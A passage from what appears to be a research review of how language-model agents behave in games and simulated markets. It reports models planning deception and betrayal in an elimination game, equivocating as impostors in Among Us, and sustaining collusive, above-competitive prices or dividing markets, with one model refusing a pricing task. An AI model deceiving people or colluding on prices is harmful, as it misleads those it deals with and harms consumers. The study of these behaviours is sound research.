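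An entrant who worked for an AI negotiation company had written that trick into the prompt, so it too was instructed. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, the model that went extinct in the prisoner's dilemma by cooperating. Depending on the prompt, it could negotiate graciously or steal its opponent's secrets. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) argues that AI agents can hold an assigned combination of warmth and dominance through a whole negotiation, including combinations that people find hard to sustain. If so, an agent's manner may reflect its prompt far more than the underlying model.

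### Alliances in an elimination game

In the negotiations, the prompts set out how players should behave. Players have more freedom in a game that the developer lechmazur describes in *Elimination Game Benchmark*. Eight models, known only as P1 to P8, each make a short public statement and then rank the others as partners for private conversation. After three rounds of private messages, they vote in secret to remove one player. When two players remain, the eliminated players form a jury and choose the winner.

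All the players have the same role and none is assigned to be a liar, but they still made and broke alliances. DeepSeek R1 planned to deceive P6, telling one partner to "keep P6 trusting until we pivot". Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that it had to break with its closest ally because the ally was too strong to face in the final.

This deception was chosen, though not entirely freely, because only one player can win and everyone else must be eliminated. Late betrayal helped Kramár and colleagues' tuned agent, but here a betrayed ally gets a jury vote at the end, which gives players a reason to stay loyal. They also have a reason to remove a popular ally first, because it would be a dangerous opponent in front of the jury. These incentives are enough to make sense of Claude's decision, without reference to a human example.

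The way the players talked is easier to trace to human text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet added stage directions to its statements, such as "*Adjusts posture confidently*", although the players had no bodies. These directions gave it no advantage under the rules, and they are common in fiction and online role-play. The rules closely resemble those of reality shows such as *Survivor*, so a model may also have learned when to drop an ally from the many pages people have written about those shows. The messages aren't enough to tell whether it followed those examples or the game's incentives.

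The benchmark also reports how often each model turns on someone it has spoken to in private. This measure is broader than broken promises, since two players can talk without agreeing on anything. The ranking, by contrast, rewards survival. GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning were almost level at the top of a leaderboard from early 2025, and Gemini 2.0 Flash was last. A player can survive by being treacherous, by being trusted or by attracting no attention, so rank is a poor measure of honesty. Some quarrels arose only because players kept proposing to vote out someone who had already left the game.

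### Impostors in *Among Us*

*Among Us* gives some players a role that requires deception. Most players are crewmates, who win by completing tasks or finding the impostors among them. The impostors know who they are and win by killing crewmates until the two sides are equal in number. At meetings, everyone speaks and then votes on whom to eject, so an impostor that tells the truth will lose.

In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 text-based games in which Llama 3.2 played every role, and used a Gemini model to classify what the players said. Of the utterances labelled deceptive, 91.2 per cent were equivocation (vague or noncommittal language) and only 2.2 per cent were false statements. No type of deception predicted which side would win. Milkowski and Weninger suggest that safety training discourages outright lies but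 leaves ambiguity as a low-risk alternative.

A simpler explanation is that the players rarely made factual claims. About 98 per cent of all utterances were directives, such as a suggestion that everyone check a certain room. Only 1.7 per cent of what impostors said was factual claims, so they had few chances to lie. The low rate of lying may therefore reflect how little this model said about what had happened, rather than a reluctance to lie.

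The classifier must also have labeled a good deal of ordinary vagueness as equivocation, because it found equivocation among crewmates, who had nothing to hide. Milkowski and Weninger report that equivocation increased with the number of ejections and interpret this as a response to suspicion. But games with more ejections also have more meetings, which give players more opportunities to say something vague.

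The impostor's role in *Among Us* requires concealment, so the game can show how well a model deceives and by what means, but not whether it would deceive if it had a choice. The Elimination Game is better suited to that question, but a proper test would use a game that honest players can win about as easily as dishonest ones, and count how often each model lies anyway.

### Whether a model's style carries over

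These results could be read as showing a distinct character for each company's models. When Payne and Alloui-Cros asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to sum up their players, it compared the Gemini player to Henry Kissinger, the OpenAI player to Woodrow Wilson and the Claude player to George H. W. Bush.

Results from Diplomacy do not support the idea that Gemini 2.5 Flash, the ruthless player in the prisoner's dilemma, has a generally Machiavellian character. Of the four models Duffy and colleagues tested in Diplomacy, it broke the smallest share of its promises. The two measures differ, since one concerns forgiveness and the other promises, and a passive Diplomacy player keeps some promises by accident. But a generally Machiavellian model should not have been the most reliable of the four.

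The company name is even less useful for predicting how a model will play. OpenAI's GPT-4 never forgave a defection, while GPT-4o-mini forgave up to 47 per cent of them, although the two played under different rules. Among Google's models, Gemini 1.5 Flash cooperated in 63 per cent of its moves when matches had a 10 per cent chance of ending, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 85 per cent. Claude 3 Haiku's forgiveness fits Every's accounts of Claude Opus 4 playing peacefully, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet was quite willing to drop an ally in the Elimination Game, whose rules make peaceful play difficult.

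The evidence supports the modest claim that a particular model with a particular prompt can play one game in a recognisable way, and that this pattern can survive some changes to the game. Whether the pattern extends to other games is mostly untested, because the studies used different models, and most of those models are now at least a year old.

### Whether models recite known strategies

People have written about the prisoner's dilemma for decades, and tit for tat is famous for winning the tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held around 1980. A language model might therefore play well by repeating advice from its training data.

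Payne and Alloui-Cros reject this explanation for three reasons. The models faced unpredictable opponents and other language models, which the older literature doesn't cover. They also played differently from each other, although they were presumably trained on the same books. And their written reasoning adapted to the opponent and to the length of the match.

None of these reasons is decisive. Tit for tat is a rule for playing against anyone, so a model can recite it even to an opponent that nobody has written about. Two models can also take different lessons from the same literature. Gemini's switch to defection in very short matches looks like calculation, but it also matches the standard textbook advice to defect when there is no future. GPT-4o-mini fits the objection better, because it kept talking about building trust in matches where the usual advice no longer applied.

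The moves themselves are better evidence, and they show that Gemini and Claude weren't following tit for tat, whatever they had read about it. A player using tit for tat copies the other player's last move, so it always returns to cooperation after a round in which only it defected. Gemini did so at most 20 per cent of the time, which is closer to grim trigger. Tit for tat also never cooperates straight after the other player has defected, but Claude cooperated in 63 per cent of those cases.

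Gemini rarely cooperated in the shortest matches, which had a 75 per cent chance of ending after each round. In one case where it did, it first miscalculated the average length of such a match as four rounds, when the correct figure is 1.33, and then praised tit for tat by name. The strategy came from its training data, but the decision to use it seems to have depended on the error. Payne and Alloui-Cros take mistakes like this as a sign that the written reasoning guides the move. A single example can't establish that, but the idea is easy to test by correcting the figure in the model's reasoning and letting it choose again.

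## Pricing experiments in which the agents cannot talk

Fish and colleagues rewound finished pricing games in a simulated market, replaced a seller's written plan with a different one, and let the model choose its price again. The sellers can't send each other messages, so they can cooperate only through the prices they set. The experiment also shows how much a sentence or two in the prompt can change a price.

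### What each seller sees

Fish and colleagues used the market in which Calvano and colleagues trained their Q-learning sellers, with a cost of 1, a competitive price of 1.473 and a monopoly price of 1.925. They also ran the game with all money amounts multiplied by 3.2 or 10, in case a model treats 2 dollars differently from 20. Prices in this section are in the original units.

A game lasts 300 rounds. Each round, the prompt gives a seller its product's cost and a price above which no customer would buy. It also lists the seller's own prices, sales and profits for the last 100 rounds, along with its rival's prices. It omits the demand formula and the fact that the rival is a program. For memory, the prompt includes two short files that the model wrote in the previous round, one for plans and one for insights. The model writes down its observations, rewrites both files and sets a price.

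In a sample game, one seller opened at 1.50 and sold 88 units, while its rival opened at 3.75. By round 7 they were charging 1.95 and 1.90. By round 9 both charged 1.80, which earned each of them about 97 per cent of the monopoly profit. The first seller then wrote a plan to price 25 to 50 cents below its rival, so it does not seem to have been committed to collusion.

Before setting models against each other, Fish and colleagues tested whether five of them could price a product with no competitor. Only GPT-4 reliably found the most profitable price. Two runs with Claude 2.1 ended because the model refused to continue, and one refusal cited a concern that its advice might "take advantage of consumers". GPT-4 found the most profitable price in all 12 further runs when it could read the files containing its earlier plans and insights, but in only 6 of 12 when the researchers erased both files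 after every round.

### Two prompts, two price levels

The main experiment compares two prompts. Both open with the instruction that the model's top priority is to maximise the user's long-run profit. Neither mentions collusion, retaliation or price wars.

The profit prompt also asks the model to explore different strategies, but warns that the model "should not take actions which undermine profitability". The undercutting prompt invites risky or aggressive experiments and points out that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales. It also tells the model to settle on a strategy only when confident that no other would earn more.

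Fish and colleagues ran GPT-4 against itself 21 times with each prompt, in December 2023 and January 2024, and averaged the last 50 rounds of each game. Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level. The profit prompt led to much higher prices than the undercutting prompt (p < 0.00001), some of them above the monopoly price, and to total profits close to the monopoly level. The undercutting prompt led to an average price of 1.69, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices. GPT-4 reached these levels within 300 rounds, whereas the Q-learning sellers had needed hundreds of thousands.

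The undercutting prompt includes a fact about demand that the profit prompt leaves out, so sellers given the profit prompt might have charged more because they lacked that knowledge. To check, the researchers asked new sellers under each prompt whether charging less than a competitor typically sells more. The model answered yes 20 times out of 20 under both prompts, so a lack of this knowledge does not explain the higher prices.

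It's less clear which words caused the difference in prices, because the prompts also differ in how much risk they encourage and how soon they let a seller settle on a pricing strategy. A model warned against undermining profits may never try low prices. Fish and colleagues also report no two-seller games that use only the opening text the prompts share, so we can't tell whether the profit prompt raised prices from GPT-4's usual level or the undercutting prompt lowered them.

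### Changes to the market and the model

Both sellers also charged supracompetitive prices under either prompt in other versions of the experiment. In one, demand varied at random, and the prompt included a warning that the same price might earn different profits on different days. In another, one seller had a better product. The difference between the prompts was only marginally significant in that version, which had a smaller sample of 12 games for each prompt.

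When one seller used the profit prompt and the other the undercutting prompt, both charged more than the competitive price, but the undercutting seller charged less and earned more than its rival. The seller with the profit prompt also charged less than when both sellers used that prompt. The profit prompt's near-monopoly earnings therefore depend on the competitor using it too.

Fish and colleagues also tried to make the sellers less patient. In spring 2025 they rewrote the undercutting prompt to say that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. The results hardly changed:

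| Sellers | Average price | Average profit per seller |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive level | 1.47 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4, undercutting prompt | 1.69 | 28.6 |
| GPT-4, undercutting prompt that prefers early profit | 1.69 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.2, profit prompt | 1.79 | 27.2 |
| Monopoly level | 1.93 | 33.8 |

They see this as a sign that the high prices are robust. But the new prompt doesn't specify how strongly to prefer early profit, and a grim-trigger arrangement at about this price can be sustained with a discount factor as low as 0.17. A prompt that made next month's profit worth a tenth of this month's would have been a harder test.

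Oddly, plans were 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars under the rewritten prompt as under the original undercutting prompt, and almost every mention was about avoiding them. Fish and colleagues speculate that mentioning the future, even to play it down, made the model focus on it more.

The table's last experiment, from February 2026, consists of 21 games with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. The sellers again charged well above the competitive price. Their average price was 1.79, and they earned an average of 27.2 each. Two sellers that both charged a steady 1.79 would each earn about 32.5, so in some games the prices must have been too high or too far apart. The replication used only the profit prompt, so it shows that high prices also occur with a newer model than GPT-4, but not whether the gap between the prompts does.

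### Other models and other instructions

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the main experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, because GPT-4 would have cost too much. The profit prompt again led to significantly higher prices than the undercutting prompt, so the effect of the wording carried over to another company's model. The claim that both prompts produce supracompetitive prices did not hold for this model, because with the undercutting prompt the average price was below the competitive level and only 29 per cent of the games ended above it. With the profit prompt, 76 per cent of the games ended above the competitive level, but only about 5 per cent ended above the monopoly price.

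Garra then added a warning that someone was monitoring the market. In seven games, the average price under the profit prompt fell from 1.73 to 1.58, but six of the games still ended above the competitive price. A hidden penalty worked better, lowering the average price to 1.51. It reduced a seller's profit when prices stayed high, and the prompt did not mention it. The sellers' plans showed no clear sign that they had recognised a regulator, so they probably lowered their prices because they saw lower profits. This is modest evidence that payoffs, as well as words, affect the models' prices.

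Stronger wording can push prices too low. When Keppo and colleagues told their models to avoid collusion, prices fell below the competitive level of around 1.47, and in some versions to about 1.05, barely above cost. A seller that charges 1.05 gives up most of the profit it could have earned by competing fairly. The models seem to have taken the instruction as a request for low prices, since a model that was only calculating its best price would have had no reason to charge so little.

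A model's prices also depend on the software around it, including what that software shows it. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that sellers set up like the GPT-4 sellers, which see the rival's past prices and choose one price every round, can keep prices high even when the products are identical and the cheaper seller takes every customer. But two sellers that saw only a summary of their own past results and updated a range of prices every 25 rounds moved towards the competitive price.

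### Replacing a seller's plans

To find out why GPT-4 avoided cutting its prices, Fish and colleagues split the plans from the main experiment into 88,419 sentences and searched them for "price war" or "pricing war". They found 239 such sentences, about 60 per cent of them from games with the profit prompt.

Some of these sentences might have been plans to start a price war. To check, the researchers turned each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared it with the lists for phrases such as "Avoid a price war" and "Start a price war". Of the 239 sentences, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding a price war than to starting one.

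A model might write such sentences without acting on them, so the researchers tested whether changing the plans changed the prices. They selected three sentences that expressed concern about price wars, such as "Try to avoid drastic drops in our price to prevent a price war". They took each of the 42 original games back to an early round, replaced one seller's plan with one of the sentences, erased that seller's insights and asked for a new price. They repeated this for each sentence, both sellers and every round from 2 to 13, which gave 3,024 new prices to compare with the originals.

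The new prices were 0.039 higher on average, about 9 per cent of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. The increase was 0.058 with the undercutting prompt and 0.020 with the profit prompt. Fish and colleagues suggest that sellers with the profit prompt were already inclined to avoid price wars, so the new sentence had less effect on them.

They repeated the procedure with sentences about undercutting, and prices fell by 0.038. The procedure erases a seller's insights as well as inserting new sentences. The erasure alone might raise or lower the seller's price, but it can't explain both the earlier rise and this fall. They inserted both kinds of sentence into the same games in the same way, so the difference between their effects, about 0.077, must come mostly from their content.

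This is much better evidence that a model's written reasoning guides its actions than the single miscalculation in the prisoner's dilemma. It is weaker evidence that the model fears price wars, because the sentence in the example contains an instruction as well as a reason. A model that followed the instruction to avoid drastic price cuts would charge more whether or not it cared about price wars. The researchers could separate the two by giving the same instruction with a different reason, such as that frequent changes annoy customers.

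The effect is also small compared with the high prices it is meant to explain. Agents given the undercutting prompt charged on average about 0.22 above the competitive level, and those given the profit prompt charged even more. Price wars appear in fewer than 3 in 1,000 sentences, and the experiment covered only the early rounds, before prices had settled. Fish and colleagues conclude that concern about price wars is part of the reason for the high prices, which is about as strong a conclusion as the evidence allows.

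The rest of the plans were consistent with the prices. The researchers sorted all 88,419 sentences into 20 groups by meaning. The group most typical of the undercutting prompt was about continuing to undercut the competitor, while the group most typical of the profit prompt was about keeping prices within a range that had proved profitable. A seller can stay in such a range out of caution, without thinking about its rival.

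In Garra's replication, DeepSeek's model mentioned price wars far more often than GPT-4 did, in 1,610 sentences. About 74 per cent of the sentences classed as avoiding a price war came from the profit prompt, and about 70 per cent of those classed as starting one came from the undercutting prompt. DeepSeek's model also charged less than GPT-4, so how often different models mention price wars is a poor guide to the prices they charge. Garra did not try replacing the plans.

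### How sellers respond to a price cut

If sellers punish price cuts, their prices should fall after a rival's price falls. Fish and colleagues looked for this in rounds 101 to 300 of the main experiment by fitting the equation

price now = constant + γ × own last price + δ × rival's last price.

Here δ measures how closely a seller follows its rival's price, and γ measures how much of its own last price it carries over. (This δ is unrelated to the discount factor.) For the profit prompt, δ was 0.103 and γ was 0.484, compared with 0.022 and 0.280 for the undercutting prompt.

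With the profit prompt, a seller responds to a rival's 10-cent price cut by charging about 1 cent less in the next round. If the rival immediately returns to its old price, the seller's reduction shrinks to half a cent in the following round and a quarter of a cent in the round after that. A price rise by the rival has the opposite effect. The researchers say this is consistent with a scheme of rewards and punishments that fade over several rounds, and note that the reactions are stronger with the prompt that produces higher prices.

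But a punishment of 1 cent is very mild. Suppose both sellers charge 1.80 and one cuts its price to 1.70 for a single round. By the market's demand formula, that seller gains about 2.9 in profit that round. If its rival then reacts as the equation predicts, the seller loses only about 1.1 over all later rounds, so the cut is profitable overall. Ordinary competition would produce a larger reaction. Near the competitive price, a seller maximizing only its current-round profit would respond to a 10-cent cut by lowering its own price about 4 cents.

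The equation averages over many small price changes, so it may understate how harshly a rival would respond to a large cut. Still, the reactions it measures look too weak to keep prices high by themselves. If GPT-4 avoided price cuts because of possible retaliation, it probably overestimated how severe that retaliation would be.

Garra fitted the same equation to DeepSeek's games and found the opposite pattern. Sellers followed their rivals more closely with the undercutting prompt (0.165) than with the profit prompt (0.077), although prices were again higher with the profit prompt. DeepSeek's prices settled earlier and then barely moved, which makes the estimates harder to interpret. The link between stronger reactions and higher prices has not been replicated in a second model.

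### Bidding in auctions

Fish and colleagues ran a similar experiment with auctions. Two GPT-4 bidders repeatedly compete for an item that is worth the same to both. The higher bidder wins and pays its own bid. In a single auction, competition should drive both to bid the item's full value and leave them with no profit, but over many auctions they can do better if both cooperate by bidding low.

Again there were two prompts, one with a reminder that lower bids mean lower payments and so higher profits when the model wins, and the other with a reminder that higher bids are more likely to win. With the first, each bidder earned an average of 11.5 per cent of the item's value, which implies a typical winning bid of about 77 per cent of the value. With the second, each earned 0.6 per cent, and the bids were close to the full value.

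GPT-4 held its bids down with one reminder and competed away nearly all the profit with the other, although both reminders were true and the payoffs were the same. The incentives made cooperation possible, but whether it happened seems to have depended on the prompt. The estimates are rough, with only 12 games for each prompt, but the difference is large.

### Dividing two markets

Sellers can also avoid competing by staying out of each other's markets. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024) tests this in a game with two firms and two products, A and B. The firms choose how many units of each product to make, and a product's price is 100 minus half the total number of units of it that the two firms make. In the main version, one firm makes A for 40 a unit and B for 50, while the other makes A for 50 and B for 40. Each game lasts 50 rounds, though the firms don't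 know this, and both firms use the same model.

If each firm maximises its profit for the round, it makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other, and earns about 1,444. If each firm instead makes only its cheaper product and acts as a monopolist in that market, it makes 60 units, the price rises from about 63 to 70, and it earns 1,800. A firm could then earn an extra 200 for one round by entering its rival's market. By the same grim-trigger reasoning as before, staying out is worthwhile if the discount factor is at least 0.36.

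In a representative run with GPT-4.1, the firms divided the markets completely. Consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they paid, was about 73 per cent of its competitive level. Lin and colleagues report that firms never re-entered a market they had left, and infer that the models understood that re-entry would bring retaliation. One GPT-4.1 firm wrote that it should watch for its competitor's re-entry or "sudden retaliation".

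The evidence is less clear across all six models. Many of them divided the markets, but only a few also restricted production enough to harm consumers. Dividing the markets is weak evidence of collusion on its own, because a firm that leaves a market where its costs are higher may just be specialising. The claim about re-entry also seems to conflict with the notes of a Claude 3.7 Sonnet firm, which wrote that it had an opportunity to return to a market it had left.

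The prompt also came close to suggesting the result. It told the firms that making very little of a product, "or even none", might be justified if this earned more, especially when costs were high. That is sensible business advice, but it permits the behaviour the experiment was designed to detect. However, the prompt also told firms that they could maximise long-run profit by maximising profit in each round, which should have encouraged them to enter each other's markets. The complete division of markets in the GPT-4.1 run was therefore partly instructed, though the prompt never mentioned leaving a market to the competitor.

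Lin and colleagues chose a game with two products partly because little has been written about it, so a model is unlikely to have memorised the answer. But dividing a market is a common idea in business and legal writing, and a model could apply it without having seen this game.

### Whether models learned to fear price wars from people

Fish and colleagues say it is an open question what in a model's training causes it to avoid price wars. Nobody can yet trace a sentence in a model's plan back to the documents that taught the model to write it. Fish and colleagues point out a similarity with human managers, citing a 2024 study by Han, Huffman and Liu. In that study, managers with high cognitive skills preferred to keep prices high, while those with lower skills preferred to undercut competitors and overestimated how much they would gain from it. The lower-skilled managers also set lower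 prices in practice, got into more price wars and earned less.

This may well be evidence against inheritance, even though it looks like evidence for it. If the managers who reason best tend to avoid price wars, then avoiding them is probably the sound choice, and a capable model could reach the same conclusion without copying anyone.

Models could have picked up a wariness of price wars from business writing. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Win a Price War* links price wars to serious drops in financial performance, and Reinmoeller, in *Can price wars be won?*, reports the theory that they have no winners. Both articles also argue that a company can sometimes win one. Attitudes differ between countries, too. *The Art of Price War* (2013), from Wharton, reports that executives in China widely regard price wars as a legitimate and effective strategy. If models take their attitude from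 what they read, the same experiment in Chinese might produce more undercutting. DeepSeek, a Chinese company's model, did set lower prices, but the two models differ in too many other ways for this to be good evidence.

Parts of the plans that had no use in the game are better evidence of inheritance. One of the 20 groups of sentences was about reducing production costs, which the sellers had no way to do. In round 286 of one game, GPT-4 planned to "coordinate with the production team", and in another it planned to review its strategy every month, though the games had neither a production team nor months. People write this way about running a business, so much of the language of the plans is surely inherited, but GPT-4 may still have calculated its prices.

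A human bias that brings no profit would be more revealing if it appeared in the pricing decisions themselves. London Business School's *Price wars and the managers who start them* reports a survey of nearly 4,000 people from companies in the US, Asia and Europe, in which 83 per cent blamed competitors for falling prices, though they can't all have been right. If GPT-4 blamed its rival for price cuts it had started itself, calculation would be a poor explanation, but the published analysis of its plans doesn't cover blame.

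Further training can also lower the prices. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), GPT-4o came closest to the monopoly price under the profit prompt. Versions trained further on rational or moral preferences charged less, and the moral version charged the least. A capable model facing these payoffs therefore doesn't have to price as high as GPT-4o did, though this doesn't show which part of GPT-4o's original training led to its high prices.

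Fish and colleagues think future models may learn how sellers keep prices high from antitrust cases and from papers like their own, which describe the methods in detail. The same training could also teach a model the approved answer to questions about collusion. When the researchers asked ChatGPT in October 2024 whether its pricing advice would lead them to collude with other sellers, it replied that it would not help them collude and that such coordination was illegal and unethical in many places.

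## Tests of whether the high prices are collusion and when they collapse

The GPT-4 sellers reacted so mildly to a rival's price cut that undercutting would have been profitable, and a cartel can't last under those conditions. If no seller would punish a rival for undercutting, something other than collusion must explain the high prices, such as bad arithmetic or a habit of choosing round numbers, and a rule against collusion might not lower them.

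### Forcing a price cut in a copy of the market

*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) tests for punishment by copying markets while they are running, including the sellers' histories, their notes and the random draws still to come. The researchers force one seller in the copy to cut its price for one round, then compare its rival's prices in the copy and the original. Suppose both sellers charge 1.81 and one is forced to charge 1.63. If the rival charges 1.63 in the next round of the copy but 1.81 in the original, it has matched the cut in full.

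In this market, the same one Calvano and colleagues used, ordinary competition leads a seller to drop its price by about 3 to 4 cents for every 10 cents a rival cuts. Tran and Yu therefore count a reaction as punishment only if it is clearly larger than that and the rival's cut is unprofitable. Q-learning sellers clearly met both conditions, as they dropped their prices by 13 cents for every 10 and the cut lost money. However, they also reacted to a forced price rise, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso had found. A language model instructed to punish dropped its price by 17 cents, so the test does detect punishment when it is present.

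Tran and Yu then tested six models whose weights anyone can download, using a prompt that mentions neither competition nor punishment. Most reacted less than an ordinary competitor would. Only Alibaba's Qwen3-32B reacted more, by about 5 cents for every 10.

The result was similar in a simulated financial market, where two traders know an asset's true value and large orders move the price against them. Both earn more if both keep their orders small. In 140 tests of models that were not instructed to punish, the rival's reaction was significantly above zero only twice, about as often as expected by chance.

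### Prices that ignore the future and depend on the currency

Qwen3-32B's reaction could still be a sign of a cartel, so two other checks matter. In one, the prompt tells sellers that only profit in the current round counts, which removes any reason to fear retaliation. In the other, Tran and Yu multiply every cost and price by ten, as if the same market used a weaker currency. The competitive price and any collusive price should also be ten times higher, so the price index, which is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price, should stay the same.

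| Seller | Usual objective | Only the current round counts | All money multiplied by ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| Phi-4 | 0.85 | 0.60 | −0.09 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.26 | −0.54 | −0.19 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.86 | 2.16 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.02 | 2.16 | 1.87 |

Qwen3-32B charged close to the monopoly price even when future profits didn't count, and it reacted to price cuts in much the same way as when they did. Fear of a price war can't explain that. But most of its premium disappeared when the currency changed. Judged by the first column alone, it would have looked like an almost perfect cartel.

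Changing the currency moved the index by more than chance in six of the seven rows, so these sellers were probably responding more to the numbers in the prompt than to the payoffs. But Garra found no significant difference between money scales with DeepSeek-V3.1.

### A model that does match price cuts

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 behaved quite differently. Tran and Yu ran eight games of 100 rounds with it, using the profit prompt and memory files from Fish and colleagues' experiment. When they forced one seller to cut its price by 10 per cent, the other matched the cut almost exactly. A seller maximising its current profit would have cut its price by only 3.7 cents for every 10 cents its rival cut. One written plan was to "match the cut immediately next round (do not undercut)".

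With the current-round objective, GPT-5.2 charged the competitive price and lowered it by only 4.5 cents for every 10 cents the other seller cut. Tran and Yu also rebuilt one game in which both sellers had settled at 1.81, keeping the plans and price history and changing only the sentence about the objective. The rival now lowered its price by 4 cents for every 10-cent cut, although its plan was still to match cuts. This test covers only four price cuts in a single game, but it is the clearest evidence so far that a general-purpose model can enforce a high price for future profit without an instruction to punish.

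Tran and Yu compare the rule to a shop's promise to match any lower price. People have written a lot about such promises, so GPT-5.2 may well have learned the rule from human text. But if the rule were only a habit, it should have survived the change of objective. The conduct is plausibly part inherited and part emergent, with the model applying an inherited rule only when it would serve its objective.

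GPT-5.2 rarely turned this rule into a profitable cartel, though. Only two of the eight games settled at cartel-like prices. In another, both sellers settled at about 2.56, far above the monopoly price, and each earned 39 per cent less than under competition. Average profit across the eight games was 14 per cent above the competitive level, which could be chance. Profit in Fish and colleagues' 21 games with the same model averaged about 22 per cent above that level, but those games ran for 300 rounds, and prices were still falling in two of Tran and Yu's eight games when those two ended.

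Tran and Yu also undermine one piece of evidence from the GPT-4 experiment. Fish and colleagues had found that a seller's price followed its rival's last price, with a coefficient of 0.103, and took this as a sign of rewards and punishments. Tran and Yu fitted the same equation to gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, after telling it that only the current round counted. The coefficient was 0.21, about twice as large, even though the model priced near the competitive level and punishing a rival could bring no later benefit. The equation therefore can't be used to tell punishment from ordinary competition. Tran and Yu did not test GPT-4, so their forced price cuts don't show whether its prices were collusive, and the plan-replacement experiment still suggests that worry about price wars raised them a little.

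Models' written responses are no better as a test of collusion. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46 per cent of its responses and did retaliate, but some open models mentioned them in up to 16 per cent of theirs without retaliating.

### What reinforcement learning teaches a seller

If incentives alone can produce a cartel, further training for profit should teach a language model to enforce one. Tran and Yu trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small model with 600 million parameters, to set prices in this market. They ran groups of games with the same random draws and reinforced the choices that earned more than the group's average. They credited each price with later profits as well as immediate ones, because a seller can't otherwise learn that punishment is profitable.

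They varied the rival it trained against, then paired the trained model with a copy of itself:

| Rival during training | Price when paired with a copy | Profit relative to competition | Reaction to a 10-cent cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | about 7.40 | 0.13 | none |
| Copies of itself | about 1.50 | about 1.05 | none |
| A seller that copies the model's last price | 2.00 | 1.50 | none |
| A seller that often undercuts | 2.00 | 1.49 | 10 cents |

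Each figure comes from one training run. Against copies of itself, the model learned to charge half a unit above its cost, whatever the rival did. This happened to be close to the competitive price. When Tran and Yu multiplied all monetary values by ten, the model kept the half-unit markup and priced far too low.

The pairs in the last two rows charged the same price and earned almost the same profit, but only one pair enforced that price. The model trained against a copying rival had learned that cutting its own price would reduce its profit. It had never trained against a rival that cut first, so it didn't respond when one did, and the rival could profit from a 10 per cent cut. The model trained against an undercutting rival copied every cut, which made a 10 per cent cut unprofitable.

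Even this enforcement was weak. It appeared in four of nine training runs, two of them narrowly, and price cuts of up to 5 per cent were still profitable. The enforcement was also a by-product. A proper price war would have stopped the rival from undercutting for ten rounds, and starting one early in a game would have earned the model more than matching did, but the model did not learn to do this in any of the nine runs.

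The language models probably failed to learn the price war because they almost never tried it. They charged a price-war price only 5 to 23 times per run, out of roughly 40,000 responses to a cheat, and training can't reinforce a choice the model doesn't make. Matching is easier to find by chance because the model only has to copy the rival's last price from the prompt. Q-learning sellers, which try every price, learned the price war in 49 of 50 runs when they had thirty times as much experience as the language models, but in only one of 50 when they had the same amount.

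So during training, Tran and Yu replaced one in ten of the model's responses to cheating with a price war. The model then learned to start price wars in all four runs, but in three of them it did so only in situations like those where the researchers had forced them. At the price its copies settled on, it went back to matching the cheater's price, so cheating was profitable again.

This makes it harder to separate inherited from emergent conduct, because a reward can only strengthen what a model already does occasionally, and what a language model does depends on its earlier training. The models here were small and their training was short, so larger ones may well find strategies that these missed. But models of up to 32 billion parameters without this training tried price wars in at most 1.5 per cent of their responses to cheating.

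### Why patience matters in one study and not in another

Keppo and colleagues report results that seem to contradict the Qwen3-32B test, in which the model charged a near-monopoly price whether it looked ahead or not. They built sellers on DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, and told them in the prompt how far ahead to look. Two short-sighted sellers ended up at the competitive price, while two patient ones charged 22 per cent more.

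The most likely explanation is that the models differ in how well they can find the best price. Keppo and colleagues first checked that their sellers could find both the monopoly price and the competitive price, and the sellers came within 5 per cent of each. Qwen3-32B failed a similar check by Tran and Yu. Against a rival whose price never changed, it earned only 68 per cent of the available profit, and in many games it copied the rival's price. A seller that can't work out which price is most profitable now won't lower its price when told to care only about the present.

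GPT-5.2's prices fell to the competitive level with the short-sighted objective, which supports this explanation. But reasoning before answering isn't enough by itself. Qwen3-8B with reasoning had a higher index with the short-sighted objective in one run (0.69 instead of 0.50) and a slightly lower one in another (0.39 instead of 0.48). Prompt wording may also account for part of the gap, since the two studies worded their prompts differently and nobody has run the same model through both designs.

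The theory of collusion predicts that more patient sellers will charge higher prices, but finding this pattern doesn't show that the sellers would punish one that undercut the others. Keppo and colleagues judge collusion by whether prices settle and how high they are. They argue that high prices harm buyers whatever the reasoning behind them. That is true, but the remedy depends on the reasoning. A better model might be enough to fix a seller that copies round numbers, while a seller that matches every price cut to protect future profits will keep doing so as long as it is profitable.

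### Unequal sellers and larger markets

Keppo and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether high prices survive when the sellers differ, as they would in a real market.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted | about 0% |
| Two patient | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data, one with less | 7% |
| One patient, one Q-learning seller that has stopped learning | 2% |
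| One patient, one Q-learning seller that is still learning | 8% |
| Three patient | 36% |
| Four patient | 11% |
| Five patient | 3% |
| One patient with 32 billion parameters, one with 14 billion | 21% |

Most differences between the sellers lowered prices. In the simple grim-trigger model, one impatient seller brings the price down to the competitive level, but here a premium of 10 per cent remained. This premium need not involve any agreement, because if the patient seller keeps its price high for whatever reason, a purely selfish rival will charge more than it would under competition. In the standard market, the best immediate reply to a rival at the monopoly price is 1.66, about 13 per cent above the competitive price.

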